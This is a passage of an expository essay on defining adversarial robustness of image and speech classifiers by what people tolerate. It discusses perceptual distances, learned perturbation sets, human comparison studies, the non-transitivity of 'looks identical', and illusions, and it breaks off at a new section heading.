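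A higher score at a larger norm limit isn't necessarily progress towards the human-tolerance definition, because a larger limit can allow changes that alter what a person sees in the image. At 4/255 on ordinary photographs this risk is probably slight, since it's hard to turn a panda into anything else by changing each pixel value by at most 4. The risk grows with the limit, and it was already serious for images of digits at the limits researchers were using.

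### Distances computed by a neural network

A better distance would count the shift as small and the two strokes as large. One popular candidate, called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares how an image classifier responds to the two pictures. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Run each picture through the classifier and record the outputs of its layers.
2. Rescale the outputs so that the list of numbers at each position in a layer has length 1, then divide by the square root of the layer's width times its height, so that large layers don't dominate.
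3. Join all the numbers into one long list, φ(x).
4. Take the Euclidean distance between the two lists: d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

A classifier's layers respond to edges, textures and parts of objects, which tend to change less than individual pixel values when an image shifts slightly.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked this distance against human judgement before relying on it. They showed people a photograph and an attacked version of it, in either order, for one second each with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and asked whether the pictures were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. When the two pictures were identical, people called them different 4.1% of the time.

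The distance computed with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference. Even an untrained network with random weights matched human judgements better than the Euclidean norm.

This result comes from a different kind of test than Sen and colleagues' finding that network distances fail, so the two need not conflict. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of the network under attack, and they required the distance to be equal for all just noticeable changes. The 0.94 is a correlation between averages over groups of pictures, so it can be high even if the distance is far off for individual pictures. Also, none of the attacks consisted of a few dots or a small rectangle. LPIPS therefore seems decent for comparing common attacks, but nobody has shown that it finds the point at which people notice a change to a particular photograph.

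Laidlaw and colleagues then used the distance in what they call perceptual adversarial training. In symbols, the program looks for the model settings θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ maximum over d(x, x′) ≤ ε of loss( f(x′), y ) ],

where the loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. This is ordinary adversarial training with LPIPS in place of the norm. The replacement makes the inner search harder. A program can bring a pixel back within 4 steps by simple clipping, but there is no such shortcut for a distance that a network computes. The search instead maximises

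loss − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The second term is zero inside the limit and grows outside it, so it steers the search back toward the limit, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. A faster version used during training sometimes exceeds the limit, which matters little in training but would be unacceptable in a test. Either a separate network, such as AlexNet, or the classifier being trained can compute the distance.

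The final version of the paper reports results on ImageNet-100, which has a tenth of ImageNet's categories. The figures below are percentages of pictures classified correctly. "All five" counts a picture as correct only if the model withstands each of the five attacks listed before it. The perceptual row is for the classifier that measured its own distances. The table omits an ordinary classifier, which got 89.1% of untouched pictures right but at most 2.4% under any of the attacks.

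| Training | No attack | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Euclidean norm | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Perceptual training raised accuracy against all five attacks from 12.3% to 32.5% without training on any of them. The gain came from the warping and recolouring attacks, which change many pixel values a lot but look mild to people. On the other three attacks, training with the Euclidean norm did slightly better. This pattern is better evidence than the overall score for the idea that the network distance covers changes that a norm measures poorly.

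On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues also compared their method with training on several attacks together, using whichever did the most harm to each picture. Training on several attacks gave 21.4% accuracy against all the attacks combined. Perceptual training gave 21.9% or 27.8%, depending on which network measured the distance, and took a quarter of the time. The version that reached 27.8% was less accurate on untouched pictures, at 71.6% compared with 84.0%.

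Laidlaw and colleagues present their distance as a close approximation to the set of changes people can't detect. If it is, the 2.4% in the last column of the table is the nearest thing to a score on the indistinguishability version, and the model fails on almost every picture. But the strongest perceptual attacks may partly exploit flaws in the distance, in which case people would notice more of them. Either way, the five named attacks cover far less than everything people miss, so a model that resists them could still be fooled by other changes.

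Later work has tried to improve the distance measures. *Adversarially robust CLIP models can induce better (robust) perceptual metrics* (2025) reports that adversarially trained networks make better perceptual measures. This addresses the weakness that Sen and colleagues' example exposed, which is that an attack can fool the distance measure as well as the classifier. The approach is somewhat circular, because the best measure for robustness then comes from a network already trained to be robust under some other measure. A perfect measure would have to incorporate much of what people know about pictures.

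### Sets of changes learned from examples

*Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes attacks in general as using changes that "humans are naturally invariant to", and proposes learning those changes from data when no one can define them mathematically. For example, no formula covers all the ways the light in a room may change, but the changes can be learned from pairs of photographs of the same room under different lamps.

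Their method trains a generator g that takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z, and produces a changed version of x. One setting of z might add fog and another might add blur. To train it, a second network looks at both pictures in a pair and compresses the change between them into a z, from which the generator must rebuild the changed picture. Afterwards, the set of allowed changes to any picture is

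S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

The norm now limits z, the numbers that control the change, rather than the pixels. A small z can change every pixel if the changes in the examples did so. Standard adversarial training still works, searching over z for the fog or lighting that reduces the model's performance most.

A learned set is only useful if it contains the real changes. Wong and Kolter require that, for a real pair, some picture in S(x) lies close to the changed photograph. They prove that training the generator well enough ensures this, along with a matching result about how likely the generator is to produce such pictures. In their experiments they measure closeness by squared pixel error, so they still use a pixel distance to test the replacement for pixel distances. This is less of a problem here because two pictures that agree almost perfectly pixel by pixel do look alike, and norms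 become unreliable at larger distances.

After a first trial on handwritten digits, they applied the method to 12 corruptions of CIFAR-10 images at the highest severity and held back three others for testing. The worst-case columns below give accuracy when an attacker can choose any z up to a size limit. The smaller limit covers half of the real corruptions, and the larger covers three quarters.

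| Training | Untouched pictures | The 12 corruptions | Three unseen corruptions | Worst case, smaller limit | Worst case, larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the corrupted pictures themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random samples from the generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| On the worst cases from the generator | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

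(The paper's text gives 17.8% for the second row at the smaller limit, but its table has that figure at the larger one.)

Random samples from the generator account for most of the improvement. Searching for the worst case adds little to average accuracy and matters mainly at the larger limit, where it raises the score from 43.4% to 55.6%. The gain on unseen corruptions is encouraging, but all three belong to the same families as some of the training corruptions (weather, blur or digital artefacts). Geirhos and colleagues had trouble with two similar kinds of noise, which is a reason not to expect too much on corruptions less like those in training.

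The last two rows also have an advantage in the worst-case columns, because the same generator made both the training pictures and the attacks. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that the other methods they compare have different goals and make different assumptions about the data.

Lighting is the more natural use. From about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, Wong and Kolter learned a set of lighting changes and trained a network to label the material in each part of a scene. Under the worst lighting within the largest limit tested, training on worst cases gave 35.4% accuracy, against 27.1% for training directly on the photographs. Under ordinary lighting changes, training directly on the photographs did better, with 45.2% against 41.7%, so a buyer would have to decide which kind of accuracy matters.

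This approach moves human judgement to the moment when someone collects the pairs. Whoever photographs the room under two lamps assumes that the lighting doesn't change the right answer, which is safe for materials. That assumption is less safe for severe corruptions of tiny pictures, since Hu and colleagues found that people tolerate much less compression and frost on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. The generator can also produce mixtures that weren't in the data, such as a stage between fog and blur, and Wong and Kolter didn't ask people whether they could still recognise the results. A learned set can therefore match its examples well and still include pictures that no person can identify.

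### Whether robust models sort pictures as people do

A model that withstands every change within some distance may have learnt the categories that people see. There is evidence that adversarial training moves models in that direction.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) studied model metamers. To make one, a program adjusts a picture or sound until a chosen layer of the model responds to it as it would to a natural example, such as a photograph of a dog. From that layer on, the model can't distinguish the two. If people also see a dog in the metamer, the model has discarded only information that people don't need to recognise one. For ordinary models, metamers made from late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people. Adversarial training made both visual and auditory metamers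 easier to recognise, though a clear gap between people and models remained.

*Neural prediction decorrelation…* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026) compared robust and non-robust networks using sounds chosen to make their predictions differ. It reports that the robust networks were substantially better at predicting responses across the human auditory cortex. This evidence concerns brain activity rather than which words listeners report, so it supports the human-tolerance definition only indirectly.

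Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) ran an earlier test that compared models directly, in *Controversial stimuli*. They searched for small pictures that two classifiers would put in different categories, then asked people to judge the pictures. People tended to agree with the robust classifier if the other was not robust. When both were robust, the pictures were often unrecognisable, so people had little to judge.

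Reznik and colleagues got round that problem by making their pictures with BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The search adjusts 130 numbers that control the generator, so whatever it finds contains some object-like form. It scored each candidate by how confident one classifier was in category A and the other in category B:

score to minimise = −log(first model's probability of A) − log(second model's probability of B).

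The score reaches zero only when each model is certain of its own answer. The four robust classifiers form six pairs, and the eight categories (among them lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship) form 56 ordered pairs of A and B. The study used three pictures for each combination of model pair and category pair, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, choosing between A and B with no time limit and stating whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Every picture got ten judgements.

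| Whose answer | On which pictures | How often it matched a participant's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models | Those made to split it from another model | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four models | Those made with the other three models | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust models | All | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| Another participant | All | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine participants | All | 85.9% |
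| The majority of all ten participants | All | 88.1% |

The bottom two rows give the human agreement ceiling. The majority's answer on each picture matches more people than any other answer, so no system that gives a single fixed answer per picture could score above 88.1% here. The majority also predicts people's choices better than a single other person does. If nine people out of ten say "lion", a vote of the others predicts nine of the ten choices correctly, but two people picked at random agree only 80% of the time. A model should therefore aim for the majority's figure rather than the typical participant's, which is about 81%. The 17 models got a little under half of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

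The four models had to average 50% on the pictures made to target them, but individual models could have scored higher or lower. Reznik and colleagues simulated the case where one of the models shared people's categories. That model matched the simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, which would have left its rivals at about 38%. In the real data, people's choices within the six pairs of models split no more unevenly than 42.1% to 57.9%. So none of the four models shares people's categories on these pictures, and none is clearly closer to them than the others.

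The four models matched people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time even on pictures that all ten people put in the same category, so unclear pictures don't explain the result. When participants were certain of their answers, the models matched them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer from other people matched them 92.6% to 93.5%. Reznik and colleagues did find a weak resemblance when they gave more weight to choices that both the person and the model were more confident about. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, the two convolutional models scored 0.10 and 0.15, and the other two models' scores weren't distinguishable from zero.

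The favourable findings and this mismatch are compatible because they concern different regions of the space of possible pictures. Adversarial training constrains a model only very close to real photographs. It can teach the model to ignore faint static on a lion and use the shape of the head, and a metamer test can detect this because it starts from a natural picture or sound. But the training doesn't constrain how the model classifies a generated animal halfway between a lion and a golden retriever, since no training photograph lies within 4/255 of it. People and the model may both classify that animal confidently, but nothing in the training made their answers agree.

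The metamer results suggest another part of the explanation. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised a model's metamers about as well as other models did, which implies that each model has some insensitivities specific to it. Reznik and colleagues' table has the same pattern: models did much better on pictures aimed at other models than on pictures aimed at themselves. A search that targets a model finds weaknesses specific to that model. People may have individual weaknesses too, but no one can run such a search on a person's brain, so the 48.6% to 51.3% has no fair human counterpart. The comparison between 67.3% and 81.3% avoids this problem and is the better measure of the gap.

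Still, the gap was measured on unusual pictures from a single generator, and every judgement was a choice between two of eight categories. The models had all been trained for the same kind of robustness, a maximum norm of 4/255, so models trained with a perceptual distance might do better or worse. Reznik and colleagues used ready-made models that differed in many respects, with only one trained copy of each, and they didn't include ordinary, non-robust classifiers. The study therefore shows that adversarial training wasn't enough to close the gap, but not whether it had brought these models closer to people than they would otherwise have been.

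More of the same training may not help either. Among the 17 models, whose robust accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between robustness and agreement with people, though with so few models they could have missed a modest one. They suggest trying classifiers that learn what the pictures in each category look like, instead of only how to tell the categories apart. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2024) reports that image generators used this way rely on shape much as people do and make errors similar to people's. No one has tested on ImageNet's categories whether they would also place the border between a lion and a golden retriever where people do.

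## Why a complete specification would be a human-level perceiver

All the distances in the previous section are approximate. The more completely a specification covers what people tolerate, the more of the system's task it already performs. A specification that covered everything people tolerate would itself be a machine that sees and hears about as well as a person. The job therefore doesn't divide neatly into writing down what people tolerate and then building a system that tolerates it too.

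### One labelled photograph per category

Suppose a program, same(x, x′), takes any two pictures and answers yes if people would give both the same label, and no otherwise. This is a complete specification of judgement-preserving changes, because x′ can be any picture. The program never outputs a label, but anyone who has it can easily build a classifier by storing one labelled photograph for each category and giving each new picture the label of the photograph it matches.

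With three categories, the stored photographs might show a panda, a gibbon and a lorry.

| New picture | Same label as the stored panda? | As the stored gibbon? | As the stored lorry? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda from behind, in heavy frost | Yes | No | No | "Panda" |
| Panda with faint static | Yes | No | No | "Panda" |
| Child's drawing of a lorry | No | No | Yes | "Lorry" |
| Plain grey square | No | No | No | None of the three |

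The frosted panda has almost nothing in common with the stored photograph, pixel by pixel. To answer yes, the program must recognise a panda seen from behind and through frost, so whoever writes it has already solved the problem the classifier was supposed to solve.

An ImageNet classifier built this way would need 1,000 stored photographs and at most 1,000 comparisons for each new picture. A classifier trained the ordinary way uses about 1.3 million labelled photographs and still gets some easy pictures wrong. One clear photograph per category was already enough to make a system that meets the judgement version match people's answers on every picture, and here it turns the specification itself into a classifier.

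The argument also works for distances. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every picture that shares x's label is nearer to x than every picture that doesn't:

if h(x₁) = h(x) and h(x₂) ≠ h(x), then d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂).

Say a new picture is at distance 0.7 from the stored panda, 0.9 from the gibbon and 1.4 from the lorry. If it shows one of the three, exactly one stored photograph shares its label, and that photograph has to be the nearest. So the new picture is a panda. (Pictures of anything else need a stored example of their own, labelled "none of these".)

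Conversely, a perfect classifier f gives us an aligned distance, in which two pictures are at distance 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that "in general we cannot hope to have such a distance function", which goes a little further than their proof. They proved that we can't have an aligned distance before we have a perfect classifier.

This difficulty is almost as old as the research field. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, put the human observer directly into the definition. They divide the observer's work into a step g that extracts the features people use and a simple decision based on those features. A changed picture x′ is then an adversarial example if

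f(x′) ≠ f(x), while h(x′) = h(x) and the distance between g(x) and g(x′) is below a small limit.

They acknowledge the obvious objection that if anyone could easily model the observer, the learned classifier f would seem unnecessary. Part of their answer is that a learned classifier can still be useful when a complete specification exists but is slow to use. For example, you can find out whether a PDF file is malicious by opening it inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and watching what it does, but people still train classifiers that only inspect the file because these are faster.

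For photographs, the observers are people. Wang and colleagues cite neuroscience research on the sequence of brain areas involved in recognising a picture. This research supports their division into two steps, but it doesn't provide a program for g. An approximate g may not be good enough, since they prove that even one feature that people don't use can make a classifier vulnerable.

### Pictures that nobody can tell apart

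*Robustness from Perception* (Mahloujifar, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) proves that even a specification of only indistinguishable changes, a program that reports whether people could tell two pictures apart, would make a system robust to every change people can't detect, provided that the program had certain properties and computing time were unlimited. This is surprising because people can tell apart almost any two photographs of different pandas, so using the program to compare a new picture with a stored panda wouldn't help to recognize the new one.

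They write P(x, x′) = 1 if people perceive x and x′ as identical, and assume that P is an equivalence relation. This means that every picture looks identical to itself, that the order of the two pictures doesn't matter, and that if x looks identical to x′ and x′ looks identical to x″, then x looks identical to x″ (transitivity). Such a relation sorts all pictures into groups of look-alikes, with each picture in exactly one group. Let G(x) be the group that contains x.

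The system labels a picture x in two steps:

1. Draw a picture x̃ at random from G(x), with every member equally likely.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on x̃ and output its answer.

Training works similarly. The training program replaces each photograph with a random look-alike, keeps the label, and trains a classifier in the usual way.

An attacker limited to undetectable changes can only replace x with some x′ in the same group. G(x′) and G(x) are then the same group, so the random draw has the same probabilities as before and the attacker gains nothing. Suppose a panda photograph belongs to a group of four look-alikes, and the classifier gets three of them right. Without the random draw, an attacker can submit the fourth and succeed every time. With the draw, the system errs a quarter of the time whichever of the four it receives, the same rate as with no attacker.

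In symbols, let g̃ be the classifier's answer on the drawn picture x̃, and let ε be its average error on such pictures. Then

average over x of [ maximum over x′ in G(x) of P( g̃ ≠ y(x), with x̃ drawn from G(x′) ) ]

= average over x of P( g̃ ≠ y(x̃), with x̃ drawn from G(x) ) = ε.

The maximum disappears because every x′ in the group gives the same probability. Replacing y(x) with y(x̃) also requires assuming that pictures people perceive as identical have the same true label.

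Mahloujifar and colleagues demonstrate the method on ImageNette, an easy ten-category subset of ImageNet. The attacker can paint anything in a 40-by-40-pixel square in the top left corner, about 3% of the picture. An undefended ResNet-50 correctly classifies 99.64% of untouched pictures and 1.94% of attacked ones. For the defence, the researchers treat two pictures as equivalent if they match everywhere outside that square, so they can generate a random equivalent picture just by filling the square with random pixels. With this defence, accuracy under attack rises to 99.51%.

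That is a striking recovery, but the relation in this test has little to do with human perception. Anyone can see the square painted in the corner but would ignore it when naming the object, so adding it is closer to a judgement-preserving change than to an indistinguishable one. The defender also knows where the square will be, and could presumably have done about as well by painting that corner black. The demonstration confirms that the proof works when the relation is exact and sampling is easy.

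For real human perception, sampling would be hard. The simplest method is to generate random pictures until one looks identical to x. Even if people couldn't detect any change of up to 4 steps in each colour value, at most nine of the 256 settings of each value would be acceptable, and all 150,528 values would have to be acceptable at once. The chance of that is less than one in 10^218,000. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that sampling becomes feasible with an NP oracle, an imaginary device that instantly solves any search problem whose solutions are quick to check. Real programs attempt such searches, but no known method is fast in every case.

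The theorem also needs an ordinary classifier that is accurate on the sampled pictures. This seems a modest requirement, because a random look-alike of a panda photograph is that photograph with invisible noise, and networks remain quite accurate under random noise that faint. But P then supplies only the robustness. The labels and the ability to recognise a panda still have to come from training, whereas in the comparison argument the specification supplies everything except one label per category.

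### A chain of greys

The proof relies heavily on transitivity, and human perception doesn't seem to be transitive. A screen can show greys from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose someone comparing two grey squares can't see a difference of 2 steps but can see a difference of 4. In the series 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 254, every square looks identical to the next. If looking identical were transitive, the black square at 0 would look identical to the near-white square at 254.

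The same thing happens when a picture of a panda turns into a picture of a lorry in undetectable steps. Changing one colour value by one level at a time, this takes at most 150,528 × 255, or about 38 million, steps. If looking alike were transitive, the panda and the lorry would belong to the same group, along with every other picture. A random look-alike of the panda would then be a random picture, or static, and no classifier could recover the label from it.

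Mahloujifar and colleagues defend transitivity by arguing that if x and x′ create the same mental picture in a viewer, and so do x′ and x″, then x and x″ must too. They also object that a threshold on a pixel norm isn't transitive, because two changes just below the threshold can add up to a change above it. But human vision has a threshold too, so in this respect the norms are closer to human vision than the theorem is.

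Philosophers have argued about this puzzle for decades. *Looks Non-transitive!*, by Chuard and Corry, says that non-transitivity has been the orthodox view at least since Nelson Goodman's *The Structure of Appearance* in 1951. It gives the example of someone choosing paint for a kitchen who can't tell one beige chip from a second, or the second from a third, but can tell the first from the third.

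de Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual Indiscriminability*, defend a proof by the philosopher Crispin Wright and reduce it to very little. They assume that some physical quantity, such as brightness, varies smoothly, that a person can tell some two of its values apart, and that there is a size of difference d below which that person can't tell any two values apart. Then one can always link the two distinguishable values by a finite chain of steps smaller than d. Transitivity would make the ends of the chain indistinguishable, which contradicts the assumption that the person can tell them apart.

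Three greys from the chain are enough for a violation: the first grey, the earliest one that looks different from it, and the one just before that. In the example above, these are 0, 4 and 2. Grey 2 looks identical to both 0 and 4, but 0 and 4 look different from each other.

Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, argues that looking the same is transitive. If it weren't, she thinks, we would have to give up truisms such as "if two things look the same and one looks red, so does the other". Chuard and Corry illustrate the problem with thirty patches running from red to yellow. If every patch looks the same as the next, and the first looks red, then applying the truism 29 times implies that the yellow patch looks red. Fara avoids this conclusion by holding that at least two neighbours in any such row must look different.

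Chuard and Corry reply that this doesn't establish transitivity. Even if the full row of thirty can't exist, three patches within it can violate transitivity without making the truism false. Patches 5 and 7 may look like different reds while each looks the same as patch 6, and all three still look red.

de Clercq and Horsten make a different objection, which concerns the hour hand of a clock. Nobody sees it move during twenty seconds. Fara favours the explanation that it does look to be in a different place at the end of some such periods, but that we fail to notice. They find this absurd, since it implies that people can't tell directly whether two things look the same to them.

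An engineer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because people can't report a difference in looks that they don't notice. If Fara is right, the theorem holds for a relation that no one can measure by asking people, and the relation that experiments do measure is still non-transitive.

The paradox can also be avoided if a colour's look depends on its context. The middle chip may look slightly different beside a darker chip than beside a lighter one, so it needn't have a single look that matches both. Kistler (2013), in *Colours and Appearances as Powers and Manifestations*, develops this idea by treating a colour as a power that shows itself differently to each observer in each setting. This lets looks exist without contradiction, but Kistler still takes it as uncontroversial that people's ability to discriminate the colours of objects is non-transitive. *A Note on the Phenomenal Sorites*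 (2012) argues that even appearances remain non-transitive, in a modified sense, once context is allowed for. The theorem would fail even if looks depended on context, because P takes only two pictures as input, and no such P exists if the answer depends on what else is in view.

### How much of the theorem survives

The mathematics is sound for any true equivalence relation, so it matters whether a useful one lies close to human perception.

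One candidate is a stricter reading of "can't tell apart". Kistler notes that someone may judge two colours equal on many occasions but still, in the long run, call them different more often than chance. Suppose a viewer picks the brighter of two greys correctly 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Over 100 trials this looks like guessing, but over 10,000 it is four standard errors above it. If two pictures count as identical only when no number of trials could reveal a difference, then identical pictures must have exactly the same effects on the viewer, and having the same effects is a transitive relation.

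But the groups then become very small. They contain only pictures whose differences leave no trace in the eye, such as detail too fine to resolve at a given distance. The theorem applies to these differences but not to the much larger set of changes that people merely fail to notice in a normal comparison. That larger set includes most of the changes available to attackers.

Another candidate is to sort greys into fixed groups: 0 to 3, 4 to 7, and so on. Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest relations of this type, such as treating two pictures as identical if their shrunken copies match exactly. The groups no longer overlap, but an undetectable change from 3 to 4 crosses a border. About half of all greys lie next to a border, so an attacker can move roughly half the values in a typical photograph into a different group by changing each by one step. The random draw then replaces a 3 with a value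 from 0 to 3 and a 4 with a value from 4 to 7, so an invisible change of 1 becomes an average change of 4.

One can also keep the real, non-transitive relation and accept a weaker guarantee. If people can't detect a difference of up to 2 steps, the look-alikes of grey 100 are 98 to 102, and those of 102 are 100 to 104. The two sets share three of their five values, so an attacker who moves a single value from 100 to 102 can raise the chance of an error by at most 40 percentage points. But if the attacker moves ten values this way, the two sets share only 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, of their members, and the guarantee is almost worthless.

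Randomized smoothing, an existing defence that classifies noisy copies of a picture, deals with this by adding noise that is large compared with the attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that their method is similar but gives a stronger guarantee, because it samples from the same distribution for x and x′, whereas randomized smoothing samples from similar ones. Their method loses this advantage without transitivity.

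The stronger specification doesn't have this problem. If people give every picture exactly one label, then "people give both the same label" is transitive, and the groups are the categories. The theorem holds for that relation but isn't needed, because comparing a picture with stored photographs is a simpler argument that shows more, since it already gives the right label. The theorem would be most useful for the weaker specification, but its main assumption, transitivity, fails there.

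### Words and objects that people fill in

So far the categories have been few and fixed, but a speech recogniser has no short list of answers. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^40 strings of ten words, so nobody could store a labelled recording of each, and the comparison argument no longer yields a practical classifier. Still, a program that decides whether people would hear the same words in two recordings must contain whatever listeners use to decide what they heard, which includes more than the sound.

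In a 1970 experiment, the psychologist Richard Warren replaced the first "s" of "legislatures" in a recorded sentence with a cough. Nineteen of twenty listeners reported that no speech sound was missing. They heard the cough but couldn't say exactly where in the sentence it came. This effect, known as phonemic restoration, works even when the helpful context comes after the missing sound. Warren also described recordings of "it was found that the [cough]eel was on the …" that differed only in the last word. Listeners heard "wheel" when the sentence ended in "axle", "heel" when it ended in "shoe" and "peel" when it ended in "orange".

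Whether replacing a sound with a cough preserves human judgement depends on the rest of the sentence. If the cough replaces the first sound of "wheel" in "the wheel was on the axle", listeners still report the same words. If it replaces the first sound of "heel" in "the heel was on the axle", they probably don't. A complete specification has to distinguish these cases, so it has to include the fact that wheels go on axles, or at least that "wheel" and "axle" tend to occur together.

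Expectations affect vision in a similar way. In 1975, Stephen Palmer showed people a scene, such as a kitchen worktop, and then briefly flashed a drawing of an object. They were better at naming a loaf of bread after the kitchen than after a scene where bread would be out of place. Drivers can similarly recognise a snow-covered stop sign from its eight sides and its position at a junction. How much blur or snow people can see through depends on what they expect to see, which comes from everything they know about kitchens and roads.

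It's hard to say where this knowledge ends. To understand speech wherever people do, a system would need grammar, idiom, place names and a good idea of what people are likely to want at the time. Matching human tolerance everywhere therefore means matching human perception, including a good deal of language and common sense. It doesn't require human intelligence in general, since a perceiver doesn't need abilities such as planning. The requirement is large, but its size doesn't put it out of reach, because large language models have already learned a great deal of this kind of knowledge from text.

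### Testing a target that nobody has written down

One objection to this argument is that researchers can aim at a target without having a formula for it. They can play changed recordings to people and to a recogniser, and count how often their answers differ. If the people and the recogniser agree on all of 3,000 recordings drawn at random from a collection, the researchers can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than one in 1,000 recordings in that collection.

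Tests on people can also catch mistakes in a formal specification. One of the digit classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues examined came with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. They altered 100 digits within that limit and had 40 people label a mixture of altered and untouched digits. The classifier's answers matched the original labels on 96% of the altered digits, as the proof would suggest, but matched people's labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On 50 more digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, its answers matched people's labels on 12%.

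A program had made the 100 altered digits by moving each one towards a digit of another class, and only 37 of them changed the label that people gave. The researchers couldn't have known which 37 without asking people. This is an example of the comparison argument, since a program able to pick them out would have been a better digit classifier than the one under test. The researchers needed only a few thousand human answers instead.

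Random sampling measures only average robustness, though. To measure the worst case, it makes more sense to let attackers search for pictures and to have people judge only the ones the attackers find. The bird-or-bicycle contest did this, and its judges had to agree on each winning picture.

The other reply is that hardly anybody needs the complete specification. Hu and colleagues used only a pair of thresholds for each of eight image changes, since they cared only about recognising cars. Their requirement can't be used as a car detector, because it measures how far a changed picture has moved from its original and so requires both pictures. The tester has both, having made the changed picture, but a camera on the road has no original to compare with its frosted picture.

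The comparison argument depends on a program that can handle two unrelated pictures, such as a frosted car and a stored photograph of some other car. It doesn't apply to a specification limited to changed copies of known pictures, but such a specification doesn't cover a new car, a new viewpoint or a kind of damage that nobody thought of. Each extension to cover more of these cases brings the specification closer to the program that already recognises cars.

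### Learning without a specification

The argument rules out writing a complete, computable account of human tolerance before anyone has built a system with human-level perception, but it leaves open the possibility that a system could learn that tolerance. Learning to recognise pandas doesn't require a definition of a panda, and Wong and Kolter showed that a program can learn a set of changes from pairs of pictures.

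*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) studies whether a system can learn to be robust without a description of the changes it must withstand. The learner has labelled examples and access to a perfect attacker. It can submit any classifier it has built, and the attacker either returns a permitted change that defeats the classifier or confirms that there is none. The thesis gives an algorithm that learns a robust classifier in this setting, using a number of examples proportional to a quantity L and a number of attacks proportional to L².

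L is the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that even the best learner can be forced to make when examples arrive one at a time. If the task is to find a cut-off among 1,024 possible positions, L is 10, because each mistake can at best halve the candidates. The guarantee is much weaker for a large network. L can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the network's settings, but for a ResNet-50 that is about 800 million, and its square is more than 10^17. If the settings can be any real numbers, L may be infinite, in which case there is no guarantee. The perfect attacker is also a strong assumption, since human judges can check an attack but can't confirm that none exists.

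One result weakens the argument that human robustness proves such robustness is achievable. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) constructs a task for which a program can quickly learn an ordinary classifier from examples and a fast, robust classifier exists, but no program can feasibly find a robust classifier that does better than guessing. The robust classifier uses a hidden matrix, made up mostly of zeros, to undo the attacker's changes, and the matrix is too hard to work out from the examples. The proof relies on an unproven but widely trusted assumption of the kind used in cryptography.

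So the existence of a robust perceiver doesn't guarantee a practical way to train another one. But the task is artificial, and there's no particular reason to think that photographs contain a hidden password. Children learn to recognise animals in fog and in cartoons without a specification, although evolution contributed an unknown amount to this ability.

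## Images and sounds that mislead people

The case for the human-tolerance definition assumes that people judge a picture or recording the same way after it changes. For frost, blur and street noise, experiments support this up to a measurable level of distortion. It's harder to find out whether people also withstand changes chosen to mislead them, because no program can compute the gradient of a person's error as it can for a neural network.

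Testing the assumption also requires a standard of truth that doesn't depend on the person taking the test. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if an adversarial example were any input on which a system departs from human judgement, nobody could make one for people. They instead count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the original photograph, and they assume that their changes are too small to alter the true class.

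### Ordinary illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads. Most people think the second line is longer. A program that measures lines should ignore the arrowheads, but no version of the definition requires this. The judgement version doesn't apply because the arrowheads change people's answer, the correctness version doesn't apply because that answer is wrong, and the matching version requires the program to make the same mistake.

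Sounds can mislead people too. If a video shows a mouth saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", many people hear "da". The soundtrack is the same with or without the video, so anyone comparing a recogniser with listeners has to control what the listeners see. Warren's listeners also experienced an illusion when they heard an "s" where there was only a cough, but it was a useful one because they still got the word right.

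Illusions like these are a problem for the definition when people judge lengths, shades or single speech sounds. They matter much less when people name objects in photographs, because each illusion depends on a particular arrangement, and adding arrowheads to a photograph of a dog doesn't make people see a cat.

### A brief look at a spider

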